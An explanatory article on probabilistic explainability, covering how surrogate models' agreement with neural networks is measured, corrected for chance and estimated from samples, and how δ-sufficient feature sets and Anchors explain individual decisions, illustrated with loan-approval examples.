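# Probabilistic explainability: what it means for a surrogate model to match a network on 90 percent of inputs

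## Networks, surrogate models and the 90 percent claim

Probabilistic explainability is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its explanations hold for most inputs instead of all of them. One common form is a small decision tree that gives the same output as a neural network on, say, 90 percent of inputs. Another is a short list of facts about one case, chosen so that the network gives the same output for nine in ten inputs that share those facts. Researchers accept exceptions because an explanation without them often has more conditions than a person can keep in mind.

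### The network and its weights

A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of values, called features, and returns an output. A bank's loan network might take an applicant's income, savings, age, years as a client and property ownership, and return "approve" or "refuse". The decision usually comes from comparing a score between 0 and 1 with a cut-off, often 0.5.

The bank can print out every calculation between the features and the score, but the printout explains very little. A network with 33 features and a single layer of 40 internal units has 1,360 weights, the numbers it multiplies by before adding. Each unit combines all 33 features and passes the result through a curve, and the final score combines all 40 units. No single weight measures the importance of income, because the effect of a higher income depends on where the other features have placed each unit on its curve.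 Nobody chose the weights either, since training adjusts them until the outputs fit past loans. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

The European Union's Court of Justice faced the same difficulty in a case described in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The judges held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how.

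### Surrogates

A surrogate is a simpler model that somebody offers as an explanation of the network. It may be a short linear formula, a set of rules or a decision tree, which is a sequence of questions about the features where each answer leads to another question or to an output. For the loan network, a surrogate might consist of three lines:

1. If savings are high, approve.
2. If savings are low, but the applicant owns property and has been a client for more than three years, approve.
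3. Otherwise, refuse.

*Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (Mues, Huysmans and colleagues) prints a small decision table with this content as a teaching example. Real tables are not much longer. *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation* (Baesens, Setiono and colleagues, 2003) turns networks into rules that banks could use to judge borrowers. Mues and colleagues reproduce the rules for a data set from one large Benelux institution, with 3,123 records and 33 features. The rules fit into five lines, which pick out the bad risks using seven features, and every other applicant counts as good.

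Building a surrogate takes very little code. The recipe in *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, is to train the network on past cases, run it on those cases, and then fit a tree at most three questions deep to the network's outputs instead of the original answers. In the loan example, the tree at this stage learns from what the network decided about each applicant, not from whether the applicant later repaid.

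The agreement rate, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. It differs from accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true answer. If the network refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, a surrogate that also refuses agrees with the network but is wrong about the applicant. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict quantities and found that some surrogates closely matched their network's outputs but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data.

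### Global and local surrogates

A global surrogate is one model for all the inputs in question. The three-line tree is global if the bank uses it to explain how the network treats every applicant. A local surrogate covers only one applicant and similar ones, so the analyst builds a separate surrogate for each applicant being explained. To do this, the analyst generates many applicants similar to that one, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs alone.

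Which of them is useful depends on who is asking. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer whose credit application was rejected by a model. The customer may want to know what separates them from similar people who got the credit. A regulator may want to know whether the model discriminates, which involves its decisions about many customers.

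A local surrogate can be simple because it only has to imitate the network near one input, but it may still imitate the network poorly at that input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this on artificial data with two features. He picked 50 points where a network's score was close to one half, fitted a surrogate around each, and compared the two models' probabilities on new inputs. The average squared difference was 0.1094 close to the points but 0.0536 across the whole neighbourhoods, because the outer inputs were more numerous and easier to match.

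### From TREPAN to LIME

In the 1990s researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules that people could read. In 1995 Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for judging such rules, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* lists fidelity among them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree using the network as an oracle, which returns an output for any input, including invented ones. Ordinary tree-building runs short of examples in the lower branches, so TREPAN generates more and considers at least 1,000 before it chooses a question. It extends the tree first where the most disagreement with the network remains. Trees of at most 15 questions agreed with the network on between 85.7 percent of test cases, for a task on DNA sequences, and 95.9 percent,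 for one on votes in the US Congress. On heart-disease records the tree agreed with the network on 94.1 percent of cases. The tree was correct on 81.8 percent of cases and the network on 84.5 percent. On the DNA task the tree gave the true answer slightly more often than it gave the network's answer.

LIME made the local approach popular. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME makes altered copies of one case, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula with only a few features to these outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence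 of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and his colleagues argued that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model, so it should at least be faithful near the case being explained. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) still judges surrogates by their local fidelity, now measured as R², the proportion of the variation in the model's outputs around the case that the surrogate reproduces.

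### Two claims with the same percentage

People say "90 percent" about two quite different measurements.

Claim (a) is that the surrogate gives the same output as the network on 90 percent of inputs. To check this for the loan network, the bank runs 1,000 applications through both the network and the three-line tree, and finds that they make the same decision on 900. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that an explanation with 90 percent agreement in this sense is wrong 10 percent of the time. She concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the network it explains.

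Claim (b) is that these few features, held fixed, keep the network's output the same in 90 percent of completions. A completion is an input with the same values as a given case for the chosen features and any values for the others. Suppose the network's output for an applicant with low savings and no property is "refuse". The bank keeps those two facts, varies income, age and everything else to make 1,000 completions, and runs them through the network. The output is "refuse" for 900 of them. The test doesn't involve a tree or any other surrogate. A set of features that passes the test is called a δ-sufficient reason, where δ is the required fraction.

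*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gave claim (b) an early practical form two years after LIME. An anchor is a rule such that the model nearly always makes the same prediction when the rule applies. In a user study, people given anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) shows how allowing exceptions can shorten an explanation. In its example, a model approves a loan although the applicant's credit history is shorter than ten years. An explanation with no exceptions might have to fix six conditions, including citizenship, the age of the account and time in employment. Fixing only two, on income and on the ratio of debt to income, gives the applicant a reason short enough to remember, but might leave 2 percent of matching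 applicants with a different decision. The same reason would then also fit some people whom the model refuses. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) criticises popular explanation methods for this problem, using an explanation that is consistent with both a declined and an approved loan. The objection also applies to claim (b) at any threshold below 100 percent, but claim (b) does specify how common such cases are, which the criticised methods need not do.

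Koriche and colleagues distinguish "fidelity error", which measures how far a surrogate's outputs depart from the model's, from "relevance error", which measures how often the model's own output changes when the chosen features stay fixed. The two are easy to confuse, as the three-line tree shows. The bank measured the tree's 90 percent over all applicants and both outputs. When a refused applicant with low savings and no property ends up on the last line, it is easy to misread that figure as how reliably those two facts lead to a refusal.

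### What each claim leaves open

The 90 percent figure has no definite meaning until someone defines a match. For the loan network, the obvious choice is to count a match when both models make the same decision, but this ignores differences in probability. As Burger points out, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", so a network that scores 0.51 and a surrogate that scores 0.99 would match, even though their probabilities differ by almost half the scale. Language models can be compared in more ways. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an openly available language model can stand in for a closed one, tests whether the two make similar predictions, whether the same parts of the input drive those predictions, and whether the internal mechanisms are alike. Two models can make similar predictions even when different parts of the input drive them.

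An agreement rate needs a domain of inputs, meaning the set of inputs that the claim covers and the probability of each. Last year's applicants are one domain, and all possible combinations of income, age and savings are another. Local methods define the surroundings of a case differently. Poyiadzi and colleagues compare LIME, which in their account samples around the case itself, with a method that first looks for the nearest point where the model's output flips and samples around that. Claim (b) also needs a domain, because somebody must decide how the free features vary. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) treat every completion as equally likely. For a bank, that would give a 20-year-old with a large pension the same weight as far more ordinary applicants. Koriche and colleagues allow completions that resemble the original case to count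 for more.

Claim (b) also has to name the features held fixed. Fixing savings and property may keep the network's output the same in 90 percent of completions, while fixing age and years as a client does so in 60 percent. Claim (a) has to say how complicated the surrogate may be, because a tree with fifteen questions can match a network more closely than one with three but is harder to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats all explanations as surrogates, includes the class of allowed surrogates in its definition, along with the distribution of inputs and the measure of mismatch.

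The last thing the claim must specify is the threshold, the smallest fraction at which it counts as true. There is no mathematical reason to choose 90 percent in particular. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who wants a reason that holds for 95 percent of applicants with the same profile. An analyst can set the threshold in advance and look for the fewest features that reach it, or fix the number of features and report the resulting percentage.

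For the loan network, a complete version of claim (a) could be that the three-line tree gives the same approve-or-refuse decision as the network on 90 percent of the applications the bank received last year. A complete version of claim (b) could be that the network refused 90 percent of last year's applicants with low savings and no property, as it refused this applicant.

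## Agreement on a fraction of inputs

Claim (a) fits on one line. Let f be the network, g the surrogate, D the domain of inputs and δ the threshold. The claim is that

Pr[g(x) = f(x)] ≥ δ, where x is an input drawn from D.

The left-hand side is the agreement rate. If D gives each of last year's applications the same probability, the rate is the share of them on which the two decisions match. Some researchers report the complement, the share of inputs on which two models differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, calls this "disagreement" and gives "churn" and "jitter" as other names.

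The formula doesn't use the true answers, so the bank can calculate the rate even for the people it refused, although it never learns whether they would have repaid.

### Matching decisions and matching scores

Researchers also use "fidelity" for measures that compare scores instead of decisions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's. Their measures include the share of matching labels, the average squared difference and the correlation.

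One common choice is the root mean square error, or RMSE. The analyst takes the difference between the two scores on each input, squares it, averages the squares and takes the root. Zero is a perfect match. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses this measure for local surrogates, on 50,000 artificial inputs near the case in question. Another choice is R², which compares the average squared difference with how much the network's scores vary:

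R² = 1 − (average squared difference) / (variance of the network's scores).

A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1. A surrogate that always predicts the network's average score has an R² of 0, and a surrogate that does worse than this has a negative R².

Suppose the loan network scores ten applicants and approves those above 0.5. Two surrogates score the same ten.

| | Network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
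|---|---|---|---|
| Score for three applicants | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Score for three others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Score for the last four | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Agreement rate | | 60% | 100% |
| R² | | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| RMSE | | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Surrogate A's scores are always within 0.04 of the network's, but for four applicants the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Surrogate B matches all ten of the network's decisions, although most of its scores are far from the network's. B is the better match if the bank only approves or refuses applicants, while A is better if the bank also uses the score to set the interest rate.

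### Matching the network and predicting the truth

A surrogate can agree with a network on 90 percent of inputs and still be much less accurate. Suppose the network has two possible outputs and is right on 95 percent of inputs. Where the surrogate differs, it either corrects one of the network's errors or makes a new one. The network errs on only 5 percent of inputs, so at most half of the differences can be corrections. The surrogate's accuracy is therefore between 85 percent, if every difference is a new error, and 95 percent, if half are corrections.

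Eshbaugh measured the same gap for networks that predict quantities. He fitted a linear formula to each network's predictions and measured fidelity as the R² between the two. As a check, he trained a network on x·sin(x), which no straight line fits well, and the R² was −0.01.

He then trained a network to predict medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, the surrogate had 0.67, and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on the data had 0.78. Somebody who wanted a simple formula for insurance costs would have done better to use the ordinary regression than the surrogate.

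This is less surprising given that the network's advantage over the linear regression was 0.09 and the surrogate missed 8 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, so it could lose that entire advantage. A linear surrogate can't beat the linear regression on the data used to fit them both, because least squares already finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error there. The surrogate also copies some of the network's errors. Eshbaugh gives no intervals for these figures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

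In his experiment with California house prices, he trained the models on the middle 80 percent of the income range and tested them on that range and on the richest tenth. The surrogate's fidelity to the network, measured by R², was about 0.65 in both, but its accuracy relative to the network changed. Its RMSE against the true prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. The network's own RMSE rose from 0.519 to 0.927, and the surrogate avoided some of this increase because it copied the network imperfectly.

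### Percentages from inside language models

Research on language models uses several more percentages that look like agreement rates. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents those activations as a combination of a few features, then approximately reconstructs the activations from those features.

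One measure of the reconstruction is the share of variance explained, which is R² applied to activations. In some models, nearly all the variation lies along a single direction, so an autoencoder can score very high just by reproducing that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders for the model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but leave 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

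Another measure, "loss recovered", starts from the model's loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts text badly. Researchers run the model three times: unchanged, with the reconstruction in place of the original activations, and with those activations set to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

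Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and zeros raise it to 12.0. The autoencoder has recovered 95 percent. If zeros had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have recovered 75 percent. The score depends heavily on how much the zeros raise the loss, which is usually a lot.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) criticised the measure for this reason. Their autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computing power. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, still includes loss recovered as a standard measure but treats good scores on such measures as necessary but not sufficient.

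The measure closest to the agreement rate is the share of cases in which the most likely next token stays the same. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports it alongside variance explained, for a model trained on medical histories. Autoencoders at two layers each explained more than 99.7 percent of the variance, and the model's top prediction stayed the same in 98.6 and 98.1 percent of cases. The model correctly predicted only 18.3 percent of the hidden diagnoses in its test set, so preserving its predictions does not mean predicting disease accurately.

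Replacing more of a model sharply lowers the agreement rate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a large part of every layer in an 18-layer language model with more readable components called cross-layer transcoders. The replacement model gave the same top token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. To exclude trivial prompts, they used only those that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Matching the original on these prompts therefore means giving the right answer, and the rate on ordinary text could be quite different. Barez and colleagues still cite about 50 percent in their 2026 survey.

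The ranking of two methods can reverse depending on whether they are compared on a layer's outputs or on the whole model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a cruder method that keeps only the most active of a layer's original units and adds a trained linear correction. The transcoders reconstructed the layers' outputs better, but the cruder method kept the whole model's predictions closer to the original. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

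### The rule that approves everyone

R² is zero for a constant guess, and loss recovered is zero for zeroed activations. An agreement rate has no such built-in baseline, so a surrogate that agrees with the network on 90 percent of inputs may do no better than a constant guess.

Suppose the loan network refuses 10 percent of applicants. The rule "approve everyone" then agrees with the network on 90 percent of applicants, even though it ignores their features and gets every refusal wrong. In general, a surrogate that always gives the network's most common output agrees with the network as often as that output occurs.

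Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare two people's judgements, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if the two models decided independently, each approving and refusing as often as it does now. For "approve everyone", the chance that both approve is 0.9 × 1 and the chance that both refuse is 0.1 × 0, so p_e is 0.9. The observed rate is also 0.9, so kappa is 0 / 0.1 = 0. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is always 0 when exactly one of the two models always gives the same answer.

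Suppose the three-line tree also agrees on 900 of 1,000 applicants, but refuses 100 people, as the network does. The tree must then approve 50 people whom the network refuses, and refuse 50 whom it approves. Expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. As Klein and colleagues explain, when one model gives each answer as often as the other does, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, filling in the rest at random, to reach the observed agreement. A tree that copied 44 percent of the network's decisions and refused a random tenth of the remaining applicants would also reach 90 percent agreement.

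If the network and the tree each refused half of all applicants, expected agreement would be only 0.5. The same 90 percent agreement would then give a kappa of 0.8.

The difference is easy to see when agreement is measured separately for each output. "Approve everyone" matches 100 percent of the network's approvals and none of its refusals. The tree that refuses 100 people matches 94 percent of the approvals and 50 percent of the refusals. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) reports separate rates like these in some of its experiments.

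Real comparisons show the same effect. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. They agreed on 80.8 percent of one group of cases, with a kappa of 0.42, and on 82.3 percent of another, where kappa was only 0.35.

Kappa also has a drawback, because it falls when the two models give an output at different rates. Suppose the network refuses 10 percent of applicants, and a tree refuses half of those and no one else. The tree agrees with the network on 95 percent of applicants, but its kappa is only 0.64, the highest possible for a surrogate that refuses 5 percent. A reader therefore needs both models' refusal rates as well as kappa.

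Burger applies a similar correction to scores. His "Target-Model Skill" is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's average squared error to that of a constant guess. For the artificial-data surrogates described earlier, it averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhoods. Close to the points they were meant to explain, it averaged 0.26, meaning their squared error was only about a quarter lower than that of a constant guess.

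### Why two accurate models have to agree

High agreement can also come from accuracy alone. Suppose two classifiers with two possible outputs are right on 95 and 94 percent of inputs. They disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. This happens on at most 11 percent of inputs, so they agree on at least 89 percent.

Let b be the percentage of inputs on which both models are wrong. The first is wrong alone on 5 − b percent and the second on 6 − b percent, so they disagree on 11 − 2b percent. Since b must be between 0 and 5, the models must agree on between 89 percent of inputs (when b is 0) and 99 percent (when b is 5), however they work internally.

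For any number of possible outputs, the rate at which two models disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives both limits, and *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper one.

A model can therefore match the network on about 90 percent of inputs without having been fitted to it. If the bank trained a second model on repayment records alone, and it reached 94 percent accuracy, it would agree with a 95 percent accurate network on at least 89 percent of applicants. If the two made their errors independently, the expected agreement would be 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.06, or 89.6 percent.

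For less accurate models, the limits are wider and the agreement rate is more informative. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree was 81.8 percent accurate and its network was 84.5 percent accurate, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 66.3 to 97.3 percent of inputs. They agreed on 94.1 percent, which is close to the maximum, so the tree must have repeated many of the network's errors.

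Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency, which is kappa calculated only from whether each of two observers is right or wrong on each input. For the 95 and 94 percent classifiers, an agreement rate of 90 percent gives an error consistency of (0.90 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.04. They found that error consistency between people and image-recognition networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures whose textures came from a different object. They also found that it was higher between networks than between people. Even a high error consistency would not prove that two models share a mechanism.

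### Estimating the rate from a sample

It is usually impossible to run both models on the whole domain, particularly if it includes future applicants. The analyst instead draws a random sample from D, runs both models on it and counts the matches. The sample must be held out, meaning that it wasn't used to build the surrogate. A tree-building program fits the tree's questions to the cases it is given, including their accidental patterns, so the tree's agreement rate on those cases is too high. A held-out sample is easy to get here, because the comparison requires only the network's outputs and not the true answers.

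Suppose the tree matches the network on 270 of 300 held-out applications. The estimate is 90 percent, but another 300 applications would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Wilson's method suits proportions. With p for the observed rate, n for the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

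[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.9 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent. The bank can say that the tree's agreement rate is around 90 percent, but it can't say "at least 90 percent" with much confidence. To make that claim with 95 percent confidence, the bank would need 279 matches in 300, or 93 percent, under the one-sided version of the same method. The interval narrows slowly as the sample grows. With 2,700 matches in 3,000, it still runs from 88.9 to 91.0 percent.

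If the true match rate were 90 percent, the chance of 29 matches in a row would be 0.9 to the power of 29, or 4.7 percent. A lower true rate would make the chance even smaller. So 29 matches in 29 inputs support "at least 90 percent" with 95 percent confidence, while 28 in 28 are just too few, because the chance of that result is 5.2 percent. If there is one mismatch, the bank needs 46 inputs. To support "at least 99 percent", it needs 299 matches in 299. As a rule of thumb, the number of inputs needed when there are no mismatches is 3 divided by the share of mismatches that the claim allows.

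A very small sample gives little information about the true success rate, even when every case succeeds. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses open language models to re-test a finding about how language models plan rhymes. In each of two settings, all four prompts showed the expected effect, but the exact 95 percent interval for the success rate ran from 40 to 100 percent.

These calculations assume that the sampled inputs are independent draws from D. If the 300 applications came from 100 people who each applied three times with almost the same details, they would contain much less information than 300 independent applications.

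Kappa needs a confidence interval too, and it is often wide. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating it with the bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on many new samples of the same size, each drawn from the existing sample with repeats allowed. In their simulations of error consistency with a true value of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 inputs. They also re-examined published comparisons of vision networks with people and found that many of the reported differences between networks were not statistically significant.

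### Picking the best of many surrogates

The intervals above apply to one surrogate chosen before the test. An analyst may instead build twenty trees with different settings, test them all on the same 300 applications and report the best. That tree's measured agreement rate is likely to be higher than its true rate, because it scored best partly by chance.

Suppose all twenty trees have a true agreement rate of 90 percent. Their observed rates on 300 applications will scatter around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If their sampling errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 93 percent on average. The analyst would then report a three-point improvement that is due only to chance.

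Testing many trees also makes a pass mark less reliable. A tree with a true rate of 89 percent has a 3.4 percent chance of matching the network on all 29 of 29 inputs. Among twenty such trees, again assuming independent results, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one does. Trees built from the same data tend to match and fail on the same inputs, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear unless the trees are practically identical.

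*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an extreme case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper does the same with a language model that has random weights, and finds many internal measurements that appear to track whether a film review is positive.

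The simplest remedy is to pick the best tree on one sample and report its agreement rate on a second, separate sample. If there is only one sample, the analyst can divide the permitted 5 percent risk by the number of trees. With twenty trees, each may have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing by luck, so claiming "at least 90 percent" agreement requires 57 matches in a row instead of 29.

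## Feature subsets that settle the output most of the time

Claim (b) relaxes an older and stricter claim, that certain features of a case guarantee the network's output whatever values the other features take. A set of features with this property is a sufficient reason. If f is the network, x the case and S the set of features, S is a sufficient reason when

f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S.

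Many researchers call such a set an abductive explanation, and some use either name only for sets without superfluous features.

If the loan network always made the same decision as the three-line tree, low savings and no property would be a sufficient reason for a refusal. The tree refuses everyone with those two features, whatever their age, income or years as a client. High savings alone would be a sufficient reason for an approval.

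A case can have more than one sufficient reason. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, use the example of a function that outputs 1 if a string of eight binary digits contains three zeros in a row. The string 01000010 has four zeros in a row, so the first three of them are a sufficient reason for the output, and so are the last three.

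### Allowing exceptions

Wäldchen and colleagues use images to explain why sufficient reasons are often too long to be useful. Altering a small patch of a picture is often enough to change a classifier's output. A sufficient reason must rule out every such change, so it has to fix a large part of the picture, even if the object that led to the output is small.

They therefore defined a version that tolerates exceptions, which they called a "δ-relevant set". Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, call it a δ-sufficient reason. The condition is

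Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z has the same values as x on S] ≥ δ, where z is drawn from the domain D.

If all inputs are equally likely, this probability is the number of completions with the output f(x) divided by the total number of completions. Otherwise, likelier completions count for more. If δ is 1 and every input is possible, the condition is the same as the strict definition.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of a small decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. Fixing two features at the values they have in one particular input leaves four possible inputs, all with the same output. Fixing only one of those two features leaves 16 possible inputs, of which 15 (93.75 percent) have that output, so this one feature is enough at a threshold of 93 percent but not at 95 percent.

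### A fact that weakens the explanation

If S is a strict sufficient reason, adding a feature to it preserves the guarantee, because this only removes completions and all the remaining ones still have the same output. But when S settles the output with probability below 100 percent, fixing another feature can make the output less certain, even with only two features.

Suppose a network decides loan applications using two yes-or-no features: x1 is 1 if the applicant already has another loan, and x2 is 1 if somebody guarantees the new one. The network outputs 0 (refuse) when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and 1 (approve) otherwise. All four inputs are equally likely. The example input is (1,1), an applicant with another loan and a guarantor, whom the network approves.

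| Features held fixed | Completions | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 3/4 |
| x1 = 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 |
| x2 = 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | 1 |
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | (1,1) | 1 |

Fixing x1 lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2. The applicant has another loan and the network uses that fact, but it counts against approval. With a threshold of 0.7, the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason and x1 alone is not.

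The 3/4 is the average of 1/2 for applicants who have another loan and 1 for those who don't. In general, whenever one value of a feature raises the share of approvals above the average, another value must lower it. If the network still approves some applicants with that other value, mentioning only that feature weakens their explanations.

### What counts as a minimal explanation

People prefer short explanations, so researchers look for sets without unnecessary features, which they define in three ways. A smallest set has the fewest features of any set that reaches the threshold. A subset-minimal set reaches the threshold, but none of its proper subsets do. A locally minimal set reaches the threshold, but removing any single feature takes it below.

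Even when a subset must settle the output every time, a subset-minimal set need not be a smallest one. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) give the example of a function that outputs 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. For the input (1,1,1), x1 alone is a smallest sufficient reason. The pair x2 and x3 is also sufficient, but neither feature is sufficient alone, so the pair is subset-minimal even though it is twice as large.

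For strict sufficient reasons, subset-minimal and locally minimal mean the same thing. If a smaller set is sufficient, every set between it and the original is too, so the analyst can reach it by removing one feature at a time. When exceptions are allowed, the sets in between may not be sufficient. Arenas and colleagues show this with a tree that outputs 0 when exactly two of its three features are 1, and 1 otherwise. The case is again (1,1,1), so the output is 1.

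- With nothing fixed, five of the eight inputs give 1, so the probability is 5/8.
- With any one feature fixed, it is 1/2.
- With any two fixed, it is still 1/2.
- With all three fixed, it is 1.

At a threshold of 5/8, the full set is locally minimal, because removing any one feature lowers the probability to 1/2. Yet removing all three gives the empty set, which reaches the threshold. So a bank may be correct in telling an applicant that it can't leave out any one of the listed facts, even though it could leave out several together.

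A smallest set can also be uninformative. In the two-feature example with a threshold of 0.7, the smallest explanation of the approval is the empty set. It meets the definition, but the applicant learns only that the network approves most people.

The usual search for a strict sufficient reason starts with all the features and tries to remove each in turn. One pass is enough to find a subset-minimal set. If the reason is allowed exceptions, this method can stop too early. In the three-feature example, it stops without removing any features. Starting from the empty set and adding features has a similar problem. If the threshold is 0.9, the first feature lowers the probability, the second leaves it unchanged, and only the third raises it.

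Izza and colleagues accept locally minimal sets and describe a single pass for finding them, but one pass does not always find one. In the two-feature example with a threshold of 0.7, a pass that tries to remove x2 first has to keep it, because x1 alone has a probability of 1/2. The pass then removes x1 and ends with x2. But x2 can now be removed too, because the empty set has a probability of 3/4. The search must therefore repeat its passes until no more features can be removed, as the version by Arenas and colleagues does.

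These failures seem to be uncommon in practice. When Izza and colleagues tested decision trees and other fairly simple models, the sets they computed were usually subset-minimal. This is useful evidence for small models on tabular data, but it does not cover large neural networks.

### Anchors

The Anchors method of Ribeiro and colleagues looks for δ-sufficient reasons by sampling, so it works on any model that can be run on new inputs. It measures each rule by its precision and coverage. Two years earlier, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had defined these in terms of people. Coverage was how often people think they can predict the model's behaviour, and precision was how accurate those predictions are. For a rule A that holds for the case x, the later definitions are

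precision(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z],

coverage(A) = Pr[A holds for z].

If the rule fixes the features in S at their values in the case, its precision equals the probability in claim (b). A rule can also restrict features to ranges. For a model that predicted which Lending Club loans would go bad, one anchor for "bad loan" was a FICO credit score of at most 649. An anchor for "good loan" combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000.

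In the two-feature example, the rule x2 = 1 has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. Adding x1 = 1 leaves the precision at 1 but halves the coverage. Extra conditions can never raise coverage, but they can raise or lower precision. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95 and prefer the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach it.

The search starts with the empty rule, which holds for every input, and adds one condition at a time:

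1. The program extends the current rules by each remaining feature of the case.
2. To estimate the precision of a candidate, it generates inputs for which the candidate holds and runs the model on them. For tables of data, it keeps the rule's features fixed and takes the rest of the row from a real record.
3. It concentrates on the close contests. At each step it takes one sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for the rival that could still turn out to be best. It stops when the rival is unlikely to be better by more than 0.1.
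4. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends them again. It returns the rule with the greatest coverage among those that pass the threshold.

Keeping ten candidates matters when the search builds up from the empty set, because a condition that adds little at first may be essential later. A search with only one candidate could never go back to it. The search always ends, since a rule that lists every feature of the case has a precision of 1, though it covers almost no other cases.

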